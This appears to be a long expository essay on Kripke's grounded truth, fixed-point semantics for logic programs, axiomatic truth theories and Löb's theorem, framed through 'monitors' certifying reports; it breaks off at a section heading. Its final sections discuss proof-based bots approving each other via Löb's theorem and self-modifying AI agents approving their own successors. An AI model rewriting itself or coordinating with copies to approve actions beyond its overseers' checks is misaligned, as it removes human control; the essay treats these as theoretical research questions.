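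In the bottom row, A1 and B1 are both false. B2 then amounts to "A2 is true", and A2 amounts to "B2 is false". If A2 is true, B2 is true, which makes A2 false. If A2 is false, B2 is false, which makes A2 true. So A2 is a liar sentence, although it contains no reference to itself, and no fixed point gives either A2 or B2 a truth value. The monitors' first reports still keep their truth values, so the paradox does not spread to the plain facts.

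The result in this example depends on Kleene's strong rules. Under the weak three-valued rules that Martin and Woodruff preferred, any compound sentence with an undefined part is undefined. A2 and B2 could then each get a value only after the other had one, so neither ever would, even if P had leaked. Kripke did not insist on the strong rules, and he pointed out that his construction works with any rules that keep the jump monotone, including supervaluations.

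### An operator that takes verdicts back

It is easy to lose monotonicity by accident. Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, apply Kripke's construction to transparency policies, which they model as rules that take what has already become public and determine what to disclose next. In their summary of Kripke, the jump acts on a single set X of certified sentences:

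F(X) = {True⟨ψ⟩ : ψ ∈ X} ∪ {¬True⟨ψ⟩ : ψ ∉ X}.

They describe the resulting process as monotone and conclude from the Knaster–Tarski theorem that F has a least fixed point. The theorem guarantees a least fixed point for every monotone operation on a complete lattice, such as the collection of all subsets of a set. But F is not monotone, because its second half certifies "ψ is not true" for every ψ not yet certified in X.

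As printed, F outputs only claims about truth, so it never outputs "Snow is white" itself. We can correct this by adding ordinary truths to its output. X is empty at stage 0, so stage 1 contains both "Snow is white" and "'Snow is white' is not true". At stage 2, "Snow is white" is in X, so F outputs the claim that it is true and no longer outputs the claim that it is not. F is therefore not monotone, because enlarging its input removed a claim from its output. The printed version fails to be monotone in the same way, but with a claim about truth in place of "Snow is white".

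The problem gets worse at limit stages, which Alpay and Alakkad define as the union of all earlier stages, as Kripke does. In their construction, the earlier stages include both "'Snow is white' is true" and its negation, so stage ω contains a contradiction about an ordinary fact.

F can also lack a fixed point. Kripke saw nothing wrong with naming a sentence directly, for example by using "Jack" as a name for the sentence "Jack is short". Suppose we likewise let λ name the sentence "λ is not true". F certifies λ exactly when λ is not in X. So λ enters at stage 1, leaves at stage 2 and returns at stage 3, and no set X satisfies F(X) = X. The revision theory of truth covers operations that withdraw earlier verdicts, but these operations do not in general lead to a least fixed point.

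The text around the formula also specifies Kleene's strong rules, under which sentences without a truth value remain undetermined. Kripke's construction requires this, but the formula's second half conflicts with it. To fix this, the second half should certify "ψ is not true" only when X contains the negation of ψ, meaning that ψ has been determined to be false. The other compound sentences can then follow Kleene's rules.

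Later, in their theorem on partial transparency, Alpay and Alakkad describe an operator closer to Kripke's. When a sentence is true or false, the operator gives a claim about it the same value. When the sentence is undetermined, they allow the claim to be labeled false and attribute this option to Kripke's minimal fixed point, but such claims are undefined there. Kripke considered making them false only in a separate step, called closing off, after the construction has finished. Doing so during the construction would bring back the problem with F.

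They also state that every sentence certified as true gets its value at a finite stage. The claim that every sentence in the "Snow is white" series is true is a counterexample, because it first gets its value at stage ω. These errors don't undermine their practical proposal, which needs only Kripke's own jump. A policy can disclose every ordinary fact about a system while leaving liar-like questions about its own disclosures unanswered.

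### What a verdict costs

A short program can compute the least fixed point for a finite set of n reports, each built from plain facts and claims about the truth of particular reports. It marks every report undefined, evaluates each by Kleene's rules, records the new verdicts and repeats until a pass adds none. A recorded verdict never changes, so every pass except the last settles at least one report, and n + 1 passes are enough. A and B's four reports need only three passes if P leaked and Q did not.

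The alternative is to look for a consistent classical assignment, which makes every report either true or false. This can be much harder, even when each report only denies other reports. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) treats such reports as points in a graph, with an arrow from each report to every report it denies. A consistent assignment then corresponds to a kernel, which is a set of reports (the true ones) with no arrows between them and an arrow into the set from every report outside it.

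If three monitors stand in a circle and each calls the next one's report false, no assignment of truth values is consistent. With four monitors, two assignments are consistent, because alternate reports can be true. In general, a circle of denials is paradoxical if its length is odd and has two consistent assignments if its length is even. A theorem by Richardson implies that any finite population without an odd circle of denials has a consistent assignment. A population with an odd circle may still have one, because a true report outside the circle may fix the truth value of a report in it.

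To see how hard the search can become, consider 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. It gives a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z" and asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody has found a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. We can turn any 3-SAT problem into a population of reports:

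1. For each variable x, add a report X⁺ that states "X⁻ is false" and a report X⁻ that states "X⁺ is false". A consistent assignment must make exactly one of them true, and which one it is represents the value of x.
2. For each clause, add a report K that denies itself and the reports for the clause's three parts. For "x or not y or z", K states "K, X⁺, Y⁻ and Z⁺ are all false".

If at least one part of the clause holds, K is false and no contradiction arises. If none holds, K becomes a liar sentence. So the reports have a consistent classical assignment exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, which makes finding such an assignment NP-hard.

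Iterating to the least fixed point is quick on this population because there are no plain facts to start from, so the first pass leaves every report undefined. The method requires no search because it does not involve choosing between X⁺ and X⁻.

The difficulty returns if we want to know why a report has no verdict. We can add a report, R, which states that all the clause reports are false. R is true in some fixed point if the 3-SAT problem has a solution; otherwise it has no value in any fixed point, so it is paradoxical. So a monitor can quickly compute which reports are grounded, but telling paradoxical reports from merely ungrounded ones can be as hard as 3-SAT.

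Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, obtains a similar result for AI systems that check their own reading of their instructions. A statement contains ambiguous terms with two meanings each, together with constraints on which meanings fit together. It claims that some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints, and the problem is to determine whether that claim is true. In one example, a system has to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. Each of these three principles has two readings, which gives eight combinations, and n terms give 2ⁿ. Young proves by a reduction from 3-SAT that the problem is NP-complete.

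The self-reference in Young's statement doesn't make it harder to evaluate, because its truth depends only on whether the constraints can all be satisfied. As with the reports, the difficulty comes from searching for choices that fit together. Young also concludes that an AI system that responds quickly cannot have checked its interpretation completely. This doesn't hold as a general rule, since a program can check eight combinations in an instant. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and those cases must be slow only if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

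### Circular endorsement in logic programs

Logic programmers faced the same choices when they gave meaning to the word "not". A logic program is a list of facts and rules. The rule "p ← q, not r" states that p holds if q holds and r does not. A and B's second reports correspond to three rules:

- a₂ ← not b₁, not b₂
- b₂ ← a₁
- b₂ ← a₂

We add a₁ as a fact if P leaked, and b₁ as a fact if Q leaked.

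One solution, from Apt, Blair and Walker's *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, is to consider only stratified programs, which exclude certain combinations of recursion and negation. A program is stratified if we can arrange its predicates in levels so that each rule applies "not" only to predicates at lower levels than the one it defines. Without "not", a rule may also use predicates at its own level. This is more permissive than Tarski's hierarchy, which puts every claim about truth at a higher level than the sentences it covers.

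A and B's program is still not stratified. The first rule requires a₂ to be above b₂, but the third requires b₂ to be at least as high as a₂. The restriction therefore excludes the program no matter what leaked, although Kripke's method gives every report a value in three of the four cases.

Melvin Fitting instead applied Kripke's approach directly to programs, producing what is now called the Kripke–Kleene semantics. An atom, the simplest kind of claim in a program, is true if some rule for it has a true right-hand side. It is false if every rule for it has a false right-hand side, or if it has no rules and is not a fact. Otherwise it is undefined. *Epistemic Foundation of Stable Model Semantics* explains that the operation that applies these conditions is monotone with respect to how much is known, so it has a least fixed point. This fixed point gives A and B's reports the same verdicts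 as Kripke's construction.

The Kripke–Kleene semantics and the stratified approach treat circular endorsement differently. Suppose monitor C approves a file if monitor D does, D approves it if C does, and there are no other grounds for approval. The program is then just c ← d and d ← c. Under the Kripke–Kleene semantics, both approvals are undefined, like a truth-teller. The program is stratified, because it contains no "not", and the stratified approach makes both false. Fitting and Ben-Jacob showed in *Stratified, Weak Stratified, and Three-valued Semantics* that whenever the Kripke–Kleene semantics makes an atom of a stratifiable program true or false, the stratified approach gives it the same value.

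The well-founded semantics (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991, *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*) rejects circular support in all programs, including unstratified ones. It finds unfounded sets of atoms and makes all their members false. A set is unfounded if every rule for each member either has a condition that already fails or relies, without "not", on an atom in the set. The semantics then uses the results to derive more truth values, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Here c's only rule relies on d and d's only rule relies on c, so {c, d} is unfounded and neither monitor's approval stands. An endless chain of monitors, each relying only on the next, is also unfounded, so their approvals fail too.

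Mutual denial is different, as Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* illustrates with a game in which a position is winning if some move from it leads to a position that is not winning. The moves are from c to d, from a to b, and from b to a. Position d has no moves, so it is not winning, and c is therefore winning. But a is winning exactly if b is not, and the well-founded semantics leaves both undefined. There are two stable models, which are complete true-or-false assignments in which every true atom has non-circular support. Position a is winning in one and b in the other.

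| Rules | Kripke–Kleene | Well-founded | Stable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ← d; d ← c | Both undefined | Both false | One, with both false |
| c ← not d; d ← not c | Both undefined | Both undefined | Two, with one true in each |
| c ← not c | Undefined | Undefined | None |

*Ultimate approximations in nonmonotonic knowledge representation systems* places these approaches in a general framework. The well-founded fixed point keeps every verdict of the Kripke–Kleene fixed point and may add more, and all its verdicts hold in every stable model. A program can compute the well-founded model of n propositional rules in time that grows roughly with n², but finding a stable model can be NP-hard, as we can show by rewriting the 3-SAT reports as rules.

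Mathematics alone does not settle whether a monitor should reject circular endorsements or leave them undefined. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, studied Kripke fixed points in which the truth-teller is false, while the liar is undefined or, in some versions, both true and false. He noted that one can also study a similar family that prefers truth. Rejection makes sense for approvals because an approval should rest on something other than itself, but the same default can be dangerous for warnings. If each monitor flags a file as unsafe only if the other does, then under the well-founded semantics the file counts as not unsafe without any further evidence, whereas leaving its status undefined would at least show that nobody has checked.

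### Tarski's levels inside the fixed point

Giving up fixed levels does not mean losing the finite part of Tarski's hierarchy. Kripke showed that all its truth predicates can be defined using T. The first is

T₁(x): x is a sentence that does not contain T, and T(x).

The first condition concerns only which symbols x contains, so it always either holds or fails. If x is "Snow is white", the condition holds and T is either true or false of x. If x is the liar, the condition fails and T is undefined for x, but the conjunction is still false because Kleene's rules make a conjunction false whenever one part is false. So T₁ is either true or false of every sentence, including the paradoxical ones. It applies to exactly the true sentences of the base language, as Tarski's first truth predicate does.

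T₂ is defined similarly, by adding to T the condition that x is built only from the vocabulary of the base language and T₁. T₁ is never undefined, so every such sentence has a truth value, and T₂ is never undefined either. The same step gives T₃, T₄ and every later finite level. The argument works in any fixed point, including the least one.

So "The liar is not true₁" is true in the least fixed point, as it is in Tarski's hierarchy. Kripke also described results in the other direction: with suitable definitions, a sentence that is grounded at the same level n whatever the facts are is equivalent to a sentence at level n of Tarski's hierarchy. B's second report is not of this kind, because its level depends on who leaked what, and it has no level if nobody leaked anything.

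## What a grounded monitor can and cannot say about itself

Kripke's least fixed point easily handles a monitor's ordinary verdicts about its own verdicts. Claims about the monitor's own reliability are harder, because such a claim is often one of the verdicts it is about.

### The soundness claim

A monitor that keeps a register of the sentences it certifies could add one more entry, σ: "Every sentence in this register is true." The register's contents are a plain fact, so the truth value of σ depends only on the truth values of the entries.

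The facts can refute the monitor's soundness claim, σ, but can never establish it. If any other entry is false, σ is false and grounded, and Kripke noted that this holds whether or not the remaining entries are grounded. If all the other entries are true, σ can become true only once σ itself is true, which no stage supplies. σ is then a truth-teller and has no value in the least fixed point.

A more modest entry is no better. Suppose ρ, "At least one sentence in this register is not true", replaces σ in the register. If another entry is false, ρ is true, but if all the others are true, ρ is true exactly when it is not true, which makes it a liar sentence. Moore's "no" to Russell was a remark of this kind.

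| The other entries | Soundness claim σ | Admission of error ρ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is false | False | True |
| All are true | No value (truth-teller) | No value (liar) |

A monitor that has made a mistake can therefore get a grounded verdict on its own reliability, while one with a perfect record cannot.

The claim "Every *other* sentence in this register is true" avoids the problem and is true if the other entries are. But it does not cover itself, and a later entry that certifies it would also need certifying. Having two monitors check each other doesn't help either. Suppose monitors A and B each certify that everything in the other's register is true. One false entry in A's register makes B's endorsement false, which makes A's endorsement false too. If there are no false entries, neither endorsement gets a truth value, because each one's value depends on the other's.

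The problem is worse for claims about all sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Every sentence is either true or not true" has no value in the least fixed point under Kleene's strong rules, even in a language with no circular reference. It could become true only after T had a value for every sentence, including this one. Kleene's rules treat "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", so the trivial claim "Every true sentence is true" has no value for the same reason.

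### Reporting a gap

Now let the monitor be the truth predicate T itself. Anyone who follows Kripke's construction can see that the liar sentence λ never becomes true. But T cannot apply to the sentence "λ is not true", because that sentence is λ itself.

The same difficulty affects every gap. The report "A is neither true nor false" has the form ¬T⟨A⟩ ∧ ¬T⟨¬A⟩. The first half is false if A is true, and the second half is false if A is false, so the report is false in both cases. If A has no value, both halves are undefined, and so is the report. The report is therefore never true, even when A has no value. The opposite report, "A is either true or false", is true whenever A has a value and undefined otherwise. The monitor can therefore truly report that it has reached a verdict on A, but not that it has failed to reach one.

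Cieśliński (2018), in *Comparing truth theories based on Weak and Strong Kleene logic*, found the same one-sidedness for a stricter kind of groundedness. "Snow is white or λ" is true in Kripke's least fixed point, but it is not grounded under the weak Kleene rules, because λ has no truth value. The distinction would matter if a monitor had to determine whether a sentence it certifies has parts to which it never assigned a truth value.

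A sentence is weakly grounded exactly when every chain that leads from it to its parts, and from "A is true" to A, ends. Cieśliński tests for this with a formula θ(x), which means roughly that θ is true of some immediate part of x. An equation such as 1 + 1 = 2 has no parts of the relevant kind, so θ is false of it. θ is then false of sentences built directly from equations, then of sentences built from those, and eventually of every weakly grounded sentence, so the least fixed point makes "not θ" true of all of them. If a sentence has an endless chain beneath it, however, the value of θ at each link depends on its value at the next, and the least fixed point never assigns one. Because θ is never true of such a sentence in the least fixed point, the test can confirm that a sentence is weakly grounded but not that it isn't.

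Cieśliński also describes a larger fixed point in which θ gives the right answer for both grounded and ungrounded sentences, but its construction starts by making θ true of all the ungrounded sentences, so whoever builds it has to supply the missing answers. Whether some other formula could do better inside the least fixed point depends on the details of the language. With some codings of a sparse arithmetical language, the weak construction finishes early, and some formula decides weak groundedness completely. No formula does so if the language has a symbol for every primitive recursive function (roughly, every function computable with loops whose length is fixed in advance).

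Suppose the language also had a stronger "not" that made a sentence true whenever the original was false or undefined. The sentence "This sentence is strongly not true" would then be true if undefined, untrue if true, and true if false, so no fixed point could accommodate it. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, who developed the revision theory of truth, treat this as a serious objection to three-valued theories. In their view, Kripke's construction works only because its language lacks the vocabulary to express the real liar, and the sentence it does handle "ceases to be intuitively paradoxical."

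Kripke did not claim to have a universal language and doubted that anyone could build one. He constructed the least fixed point in set theory, outside the language it interprets, and one can state only from outside that the liar does not become true. He suggested that people who call the liar "not true" are using a notion from a later stage of their language, reached by reflecting on how "true" got its meaning. The terms "grounded" and "paradoxical" also belong to that stage. He thought this was acceptable, since ordinary speakers have no such terms, but admitted that the need for a metalanguage might be a weakness and that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained. This hierarchy is smaller than Tarski's, because a grounded monitor can make everyday judgments about itself and needs an outside judge only to identify its gaps.

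### Supervaluations: certifying the laws of logic

Kleene's rules leave even "λ or not λ" without a value. Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations makes it true, and Kripke showed that the method works in his construction. At each stage, we consider every way of completing T so that it either applies or does not apply to each thing. A sentence becomes true if it is true in classical logic under all these completions, and false if it is false under all of them. Fewer completions remain as more cases of T are settled, so a sentence keeps its truth value once it has one.

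Every theorem of classical logic then comes out true, and so does the general statement "Every sentence provable in logic is true", so the monitor can certify that one of its own methods is sound. If we allow only completions that don't include both a sentence and its negation, the monitor can also certify "No sentence is true together with its negation."

Suppose we further restrict the completions to maximal consistent sets, which contain exactly one of each sentence and its negation. The least fixed point then makes "For every sentence, either it or its negation is true" true, although neither λ nor its negation is true in any fixed point. Under supervaluations, an "or" statement can be true when neither of its parts is, and Kripke warned that such a claim needs careful interpretation. The monitor now rejects the accurate report that neither λ nor its negation is true, which is worse than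 giving no verdict on it.

The soundness claim σ still has no value, because in a register of otherwise true sentences, some completions include σ and others do not. The monitor also cannot certify its own soundness about the liar sentence λ, which would mean certifying "If λ is true, then λ." Since λ states that λ is not true, this amounts to "If λ is true, then λ is not true", which in classical logic is equivalent to λ itself.

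### Closing off the truth predicate

Kripke offered a more direct way to assert that the liar is not true. Once the construction reaches a fixed point, we can declare T false of everything outside its extension. This step, called closing off, removes all the gaps, restores classical logic, and makes "λ is not true" hold.

But λ is the sentence "λ is not true", so λ holds in the new language even though T does not apply to it. T no longer expresses truth for the language that contains it, though it still expresses truth in the fixed point before closing off. A truth predicate for the new language has to come from a metalanguage, as in Tarski's approach.

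Closing off preserves one direction of the T-schema. It changes only cases that were undefined, so by monotonicity every sentence that was true stays true. Each instance of "If A is true, then A" therefore holds. Montague considered the soundness claim in this form, but T does not apply to some of its instances, including the one for λ. Montague's theorem covers only monitors that approve every instance, so it does not rule this one out. One can correctly assert in the closed-off language that the monitor makes no mistakes, but the monitor does not certify that assertion.

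Adding the soundness claim σ to a register whose other entries are all true makes the register unsound. In that case σ has no value before closing off, so T does not apply to it afterwards. The register then contains an entry that is not true₍T₎, namely σ itself, so σ is false.

### KF and PKF

A fixed point is infinite, so a person or program has to reason about it from axioms. The best-known attempt to axiomatise the closed-off predicate is the Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, which Solomon Feferman presented in *Reflecting on incompleteness* (1991; reviewed in Leigh 2014). KF takes Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers, and adds axioms that follow Kleene's rules. "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, and its negation is true exactly when the negation of A or the negation of B is true. "A is true" is true exactly when A is, and "A is not true"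 is true exactly when the negation of A is.

Many versions also include an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation. They then prove the liar:

1. Suppose λ is true. Then "λ is not true" is true, since that is what λ states.
2. By the axiom for "not true", the negation of λ is also true.
3. This contradicts the consistency axiom, so λ is not true.
4. But that is λ, so the theory has proved λ.

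The theory thus proves both λ and "λ is not true." It can also prove that λ is provable in it, so it proves that not everything it proves is true. Castaldo and Stern (2020) point out in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* that KF without the consistency axiom still proves that λ and "λ is true" have opposite truth values. KF also does not prove that all its own axioms are true. One axiom says that a sentence is true exactly when its double negation is true. This axiom applies to λ, and its instance for λ has no truth value in Kripke's fixed points.

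KF is nevertheless powerful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, adding a Tarskian truth predicate to Peano arithmetic, with induction for sentences that contain it, is enough to prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. KF can prove this and much more. Cieśliński gives its strength as that of ramified analysis, a theory that builds sets of numbers in levels, for all levels below ε₀, the first ordinal beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Ramified analysis corresponds to Tarski's hierarchy continued into the transfinite, so KF proves with one truth predicate the same arithmetical theorems that Tarski's approach proves with a very long series of them.

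In the 1980s, William Reinhardt proposed keeping this power and disregarding the odd theorems. He would treat KF as an instrument and accept a sentence A only when KF proves "A is true", which guarantees that A is true in all of Kripke's fixed points. He asked whether a proof of such a result could consist entirely of sentences that KF proves true. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten answered in 2006 that it could not, because the proofs rely on KF's truth axioms.

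Halbach and Horsten also devised Partial Kripke–Feferman, PKF, which uses a non-classical logic suited to the fixed points. In PKF, A and "A is true" can each be inferred from the other. PKF is weaker than KF in transfinite induction, which proves that something holds at every stage below a given ordinal by showing that it holds at each stage if it holds at all earlier ones. KF proves this principle for every ordinal below ε₀, but PKF only for ordinals below ω^ω, so KF proves some arithmetical sentences true that PKF cannot prove. Carlo Nicolai showed that PKF⁺, which adds the missing induction to PKF, proves A exactly when KF proves that A is true.

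Castaldo and Stern argue that Reinhardt's plan succeeds if it concerns inferences and not just sentences. Strong Kleene logic has no logical truths, since any compound sentence is undefined when all its parts are, but it has many valid inferences. They show that, for suitably matched versions of the two theories, PKF⁺ proves exactly those inferences that KF proves to preserve truth. Every step in the relevant KF proofs can then be an inference of this kind. This answers much of the worry about KF's odd theorems, though someone who works directly in PKF must still reason without classical logic. Feferman doubted that this was practical, writing that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in such logics.

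### Keeping classical logic: Friedman–Sheard and revision

The theory FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987, uses classical logic both for its theorems and for the sentences it proves true. Its axioms apply the classical rules for truth to all sentences, including those that contain "true". For example, the negation of A is true exactly when A is not, and an "every" statement is true exactly when all its instances are. If FS proves A, it can also prove that A is true, and if it proves that A is true, it can also prove A. These two rules apply only to sentences that FS has already proved, so one cannot suppose λ and infer that λ is true. This restriction blocks the usual derivation of the paradox.

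Unlike KF, FS thus never proves a sentence while also proving that it is untrue. FS also proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, and the purely arithmetical theorems of FS are all true. But FS is ω-inconsistent: for some property, it proves separately that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, yet it also proves that some number lacks it. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these cases. Still, the theorems of FS cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

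Vann McGee proved in 1985 that theories like this must be ω-inconsistent. His proof uses an infinite series of sentences in which A₀ is "Some sentence in this series is not true", A₁ is "A₀ is true", A₂ is "A₁ is true", and so on. Suppose A₀ does not hold. Then every sentence in the series is true, including A₀. The sentences from A₁ onward are the instances of "Every sentence in this series is true", and since they are all true, the axiom for "every" makes that general statement true as well. But the general statement is the negation of A₀, so A₀ is not true. This is a contradiction, so A₀ must hold.

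FS has therefore proved A₀. It can then prove that A₀ is true, that A₁ is true, and so on for each sentence in the series, yet A₀ states that one of them is not true. A monitor built on FS would certify every report in an infinite series, one at a time, and also certify that the series contains an untrue report it could never identify. A hierarchy of truth predicates with no lowest level has a similar problem. Albert Visser showed that if each predicate covers all those below it, such a hierarchy has no model based on the ordinary whole numbers.

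The revision theory of truth reaches a similar result through models. It starts with an arbitrary hypothesis about which sentences are true, evaluates every sentence classically under that hypothesis, and uses the results as the next hypothesis. Grounded sentences reach a stable value whatever the starting hypothesis. The liar changes value at every step. The truth-teller keeps its starting value, and so does σ when every other entry in the register is true, so the revision theory does not establish the soundness claim either.

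After infinitely many steps, the process continues from a limit stage, where settled sentences keep their values and the others may take either one. Gupta and Belnap considered two standards for accepting a sentence. One of their theories, T*, requires it to become true and stay true in every revision sequence. The other, T#, also allows a finite number of lapses after each limit stage. McGee's series shows the difference. If we start with every sentence in it false, the values run as follows (t for true, f for false):

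| Sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ω | ω + 1 | ω + 2 | ω + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ | f | t | t | t | t | f | t | t |
| A₁ | f | f | t | t | t | t | f | t |
| A₂ | f | f | f | t | t | t | t | f |

At stage ω all the sentences are true, so A₀ is false at the next stage. The falsity then moves along the series, one sentence at a time. Each sentence is false only briefly after a limit stage, so T# includes them all, even A₀, and is ω-inconsistent. T* is not ω-inconsistent, but it gives up some of the classical rules for truth. For example, it does not always include the claim that the negation of A is true exactly when A is not true, because the two sides can differ in truth value at limit stages. Gupta and Belnap did not choose between the two theories.

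### What a program can certify

A running monitor also cannot complete Kripke's construction when the base language is arithmetic. The stages end only at the first ordinal that no program can describe as an ordering of the whole numbers, so no computable schedule of passes is long enough.

Kripke determined exactly how hard it is to identify the grounded truths of arithmetic. A set of numbers is Π¹₁ ("pi-one-one") if a number belongs to it exactly when some arithmetical condition holds for every set of numbers. Whether a computable web of references contains no endless chain is a typical Π¹₁ question, because it is about whether every candidate for such a chain fails. Kripke found that the sets definable by formulas in the least fixed point are exactly the Π¹₁ sets. So for any Π¹₁ set, there is a formula φ such that n belongs to the set exactly when φ(n) is a grounded truth. A program can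 write down φ(n) from n, so every Π¹₁ question reduces to a question about grounded truth. In this sense the grounded truths of arithmetic form a complete Π¹₁ set.

No algorithm can list all the grounded truths. We can see this without the full theorem, because the grounded truths include "Program p never halts" for every p that runs forever. If an algorithm listed them all, we could run p while watching the list. Either p would halt or the statement that it never halts would appear, so we could always determine whether p halts, which no algorithm can do. The set's completeness makes the problem much harder than halting. Even a device that answered every question of ordinary arithmetic could not list the grounded truths.

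A finite population of reports that name each other individually is still easy to handle. The problem gets harder when reports can use "every" and "some" over all the whole numbers, and so refer to infinitely many other reports. A program can then at best certify part of the least fixed point. For instance, it might list the sentences that KF proves true, all of which are grounded. When it gives no verdict, the sentence may be ungrounded, or it may be grounded but not settled by KF, and no program can tell the two cases apart in general. The program's certificates now rest on proofs, so to show that they are correct, it would have to establish that whatever it can prove true is true.

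## Proving one's own soundness: Löb's theorem

The simplest monitor a program can run approves a sentence when it finds a proof of it in a fixed theory T. Assume that T is consistent, that it extends Peano arithmetic, and that a program can recognise its axioms. Gödel's codes then let T express "T proves A", which logicians write □A. The monitor's soundness claim consists of all the sentences □A → A, or "if T proves A, then A". Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts all of them. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T itself proves only the trivial ones, where T already proves A.

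### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof needs three facts about □:

- **Fact 1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check any particular proof.
- **Fact 2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- **Fact 3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is Fact 1 again, but proved within T.

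Now suppose that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then A", so T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). The argument runs as follows:

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By Fact 1, T proves □(ψ → (□ψ → A)).
3. Using Fact 2 twice, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □A).
4. By Fact 3, T proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it also proves □ψ → □A.
5. T proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □ψ → A.
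6. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
7. By Fact 1, T proves □ψ, and step 5 then gives A.

The sentence ψ resembles "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0", with provability in place of truth. The full T-schema let us prove anything from the truth version. With ψ, we can prove A only if T already proves □A → A, so a consistent T cannot prove □A → A for every A.

The converse is easy. If T proves A, it also proves □A → A, since an "if" statement holds whenever its second half does. T therefore proves its own soundness for exactly the sentences it already proves. It cannot even prove that its proofs of 0 = 1 would be correct, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

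When this monitor approves a sentence, Fact 1 lets it confirm that it has done so. But it cannot prove that it has no proof of a sentence, even one that T refutes. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T proved that it had no proof of some sentence, it would have proved its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do.

The monitor's liar sentence is Gödel's sentence G, which states that T does not prove G. If T proved G, it would also prove □G by Fact 1, and □G contradicts G. So T does not prove G, which makes G true, and the search for a proof of G runs forever.

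Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that states "T proves H" is provable in T. T proves □H → H, because this is one direction of the equivalence that defines H, so Löb's theorem implies that T proves H. By contrast, the analogous sentence in Kripke's theory, the truth-teller, has no truth value in the least fixed point.

### Approvals that rest on each other

In the earlier example, monitors C and D each approve a file if the other does. The well-founded semantics makes both approvals false, and the Kripke–Kleene semantics leaves them undefined. Now suppose each monitor approves the file exactly if T proves that the other will. Let c and d be the statements that C and D approve, so that c ↔ □d and d ↔ □c. If T proves c ∧ d, it proves c and proves d, so both monitors approve. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □(c ∧ d) → (c ∧ d). By Löb's theorem, T proves c ∧ d, and both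 monitors approve the file.

A monitor that must answer in limited time needs a version of the theorem for short proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states one, following work by Andrew Critch, and applies it to DupocBot(k), a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program searches for a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

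When two copies meet, they cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they do. This implication is provable in the theory, so by bounded Löb such a proof exists for all sufficiently large k. It is less clear how large k must be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the shortest proof of A can be than a given proof of □A → A. An explicit bound would help establish how long a search the two programs need.

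Löbian approval suits a bargain, where each side wants to know only what the other will do. It doesn't help in judging whether a file is safe, because T's proof that C and D will approve the file doesn't involve the file's contents.

### The Löbian obstacle

The soundness claim matters most when a monitor has to approve its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, called "tiling" agents because the design repeats like a tile. The most straightforward version fails because of Löb's theorem, and the paper calls this failure the Löbian obstacle.

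Fallenstein and Soares show where the proof fails for their agent, which rewrites its code only after proving that the change is at least as good as a default. An untrusted part, the suggester, proposes each action along with a proof in T, and a verifier checks the proof.

Suppose the suggester proposes a successor with the same design, whose verifier accepts proofs in a theory T′ and whose default policy is at least as good as the current one. From the successor's code, T can prove that the successor will either take its default action or act on a proof in T′ that another action is at least as good. The first case is harmless. In the second, T has to infer "this action is at least as good" from "T′ proves that this action is at least as good", which requires the soundness of T′.

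If T′ is T, Löb's theorem makes this requirement unworkable. T would have to prove the soundness claim for every possible action, so it would prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default policy, making the default provably the worst available.

An agent could avoid the soundness claim if it could work out everything its successor would do, but that would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the aim as reasoning reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent. The agent therefore has to trust its successor's reasoning without knowing the conclusions in advance.

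The simplest remedy is to bring back levels. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the claim that Tₙ is sound. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can approve no more successors by this method. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but only finitely many, even if the levels extend through the infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The arrangement also works against self-improvement, because each new version must reason from a weaker theory than its predecessor.

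The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself after proving that the change raises expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine's verifier could approve any action, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself unchanged.

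### The procrastination paradox

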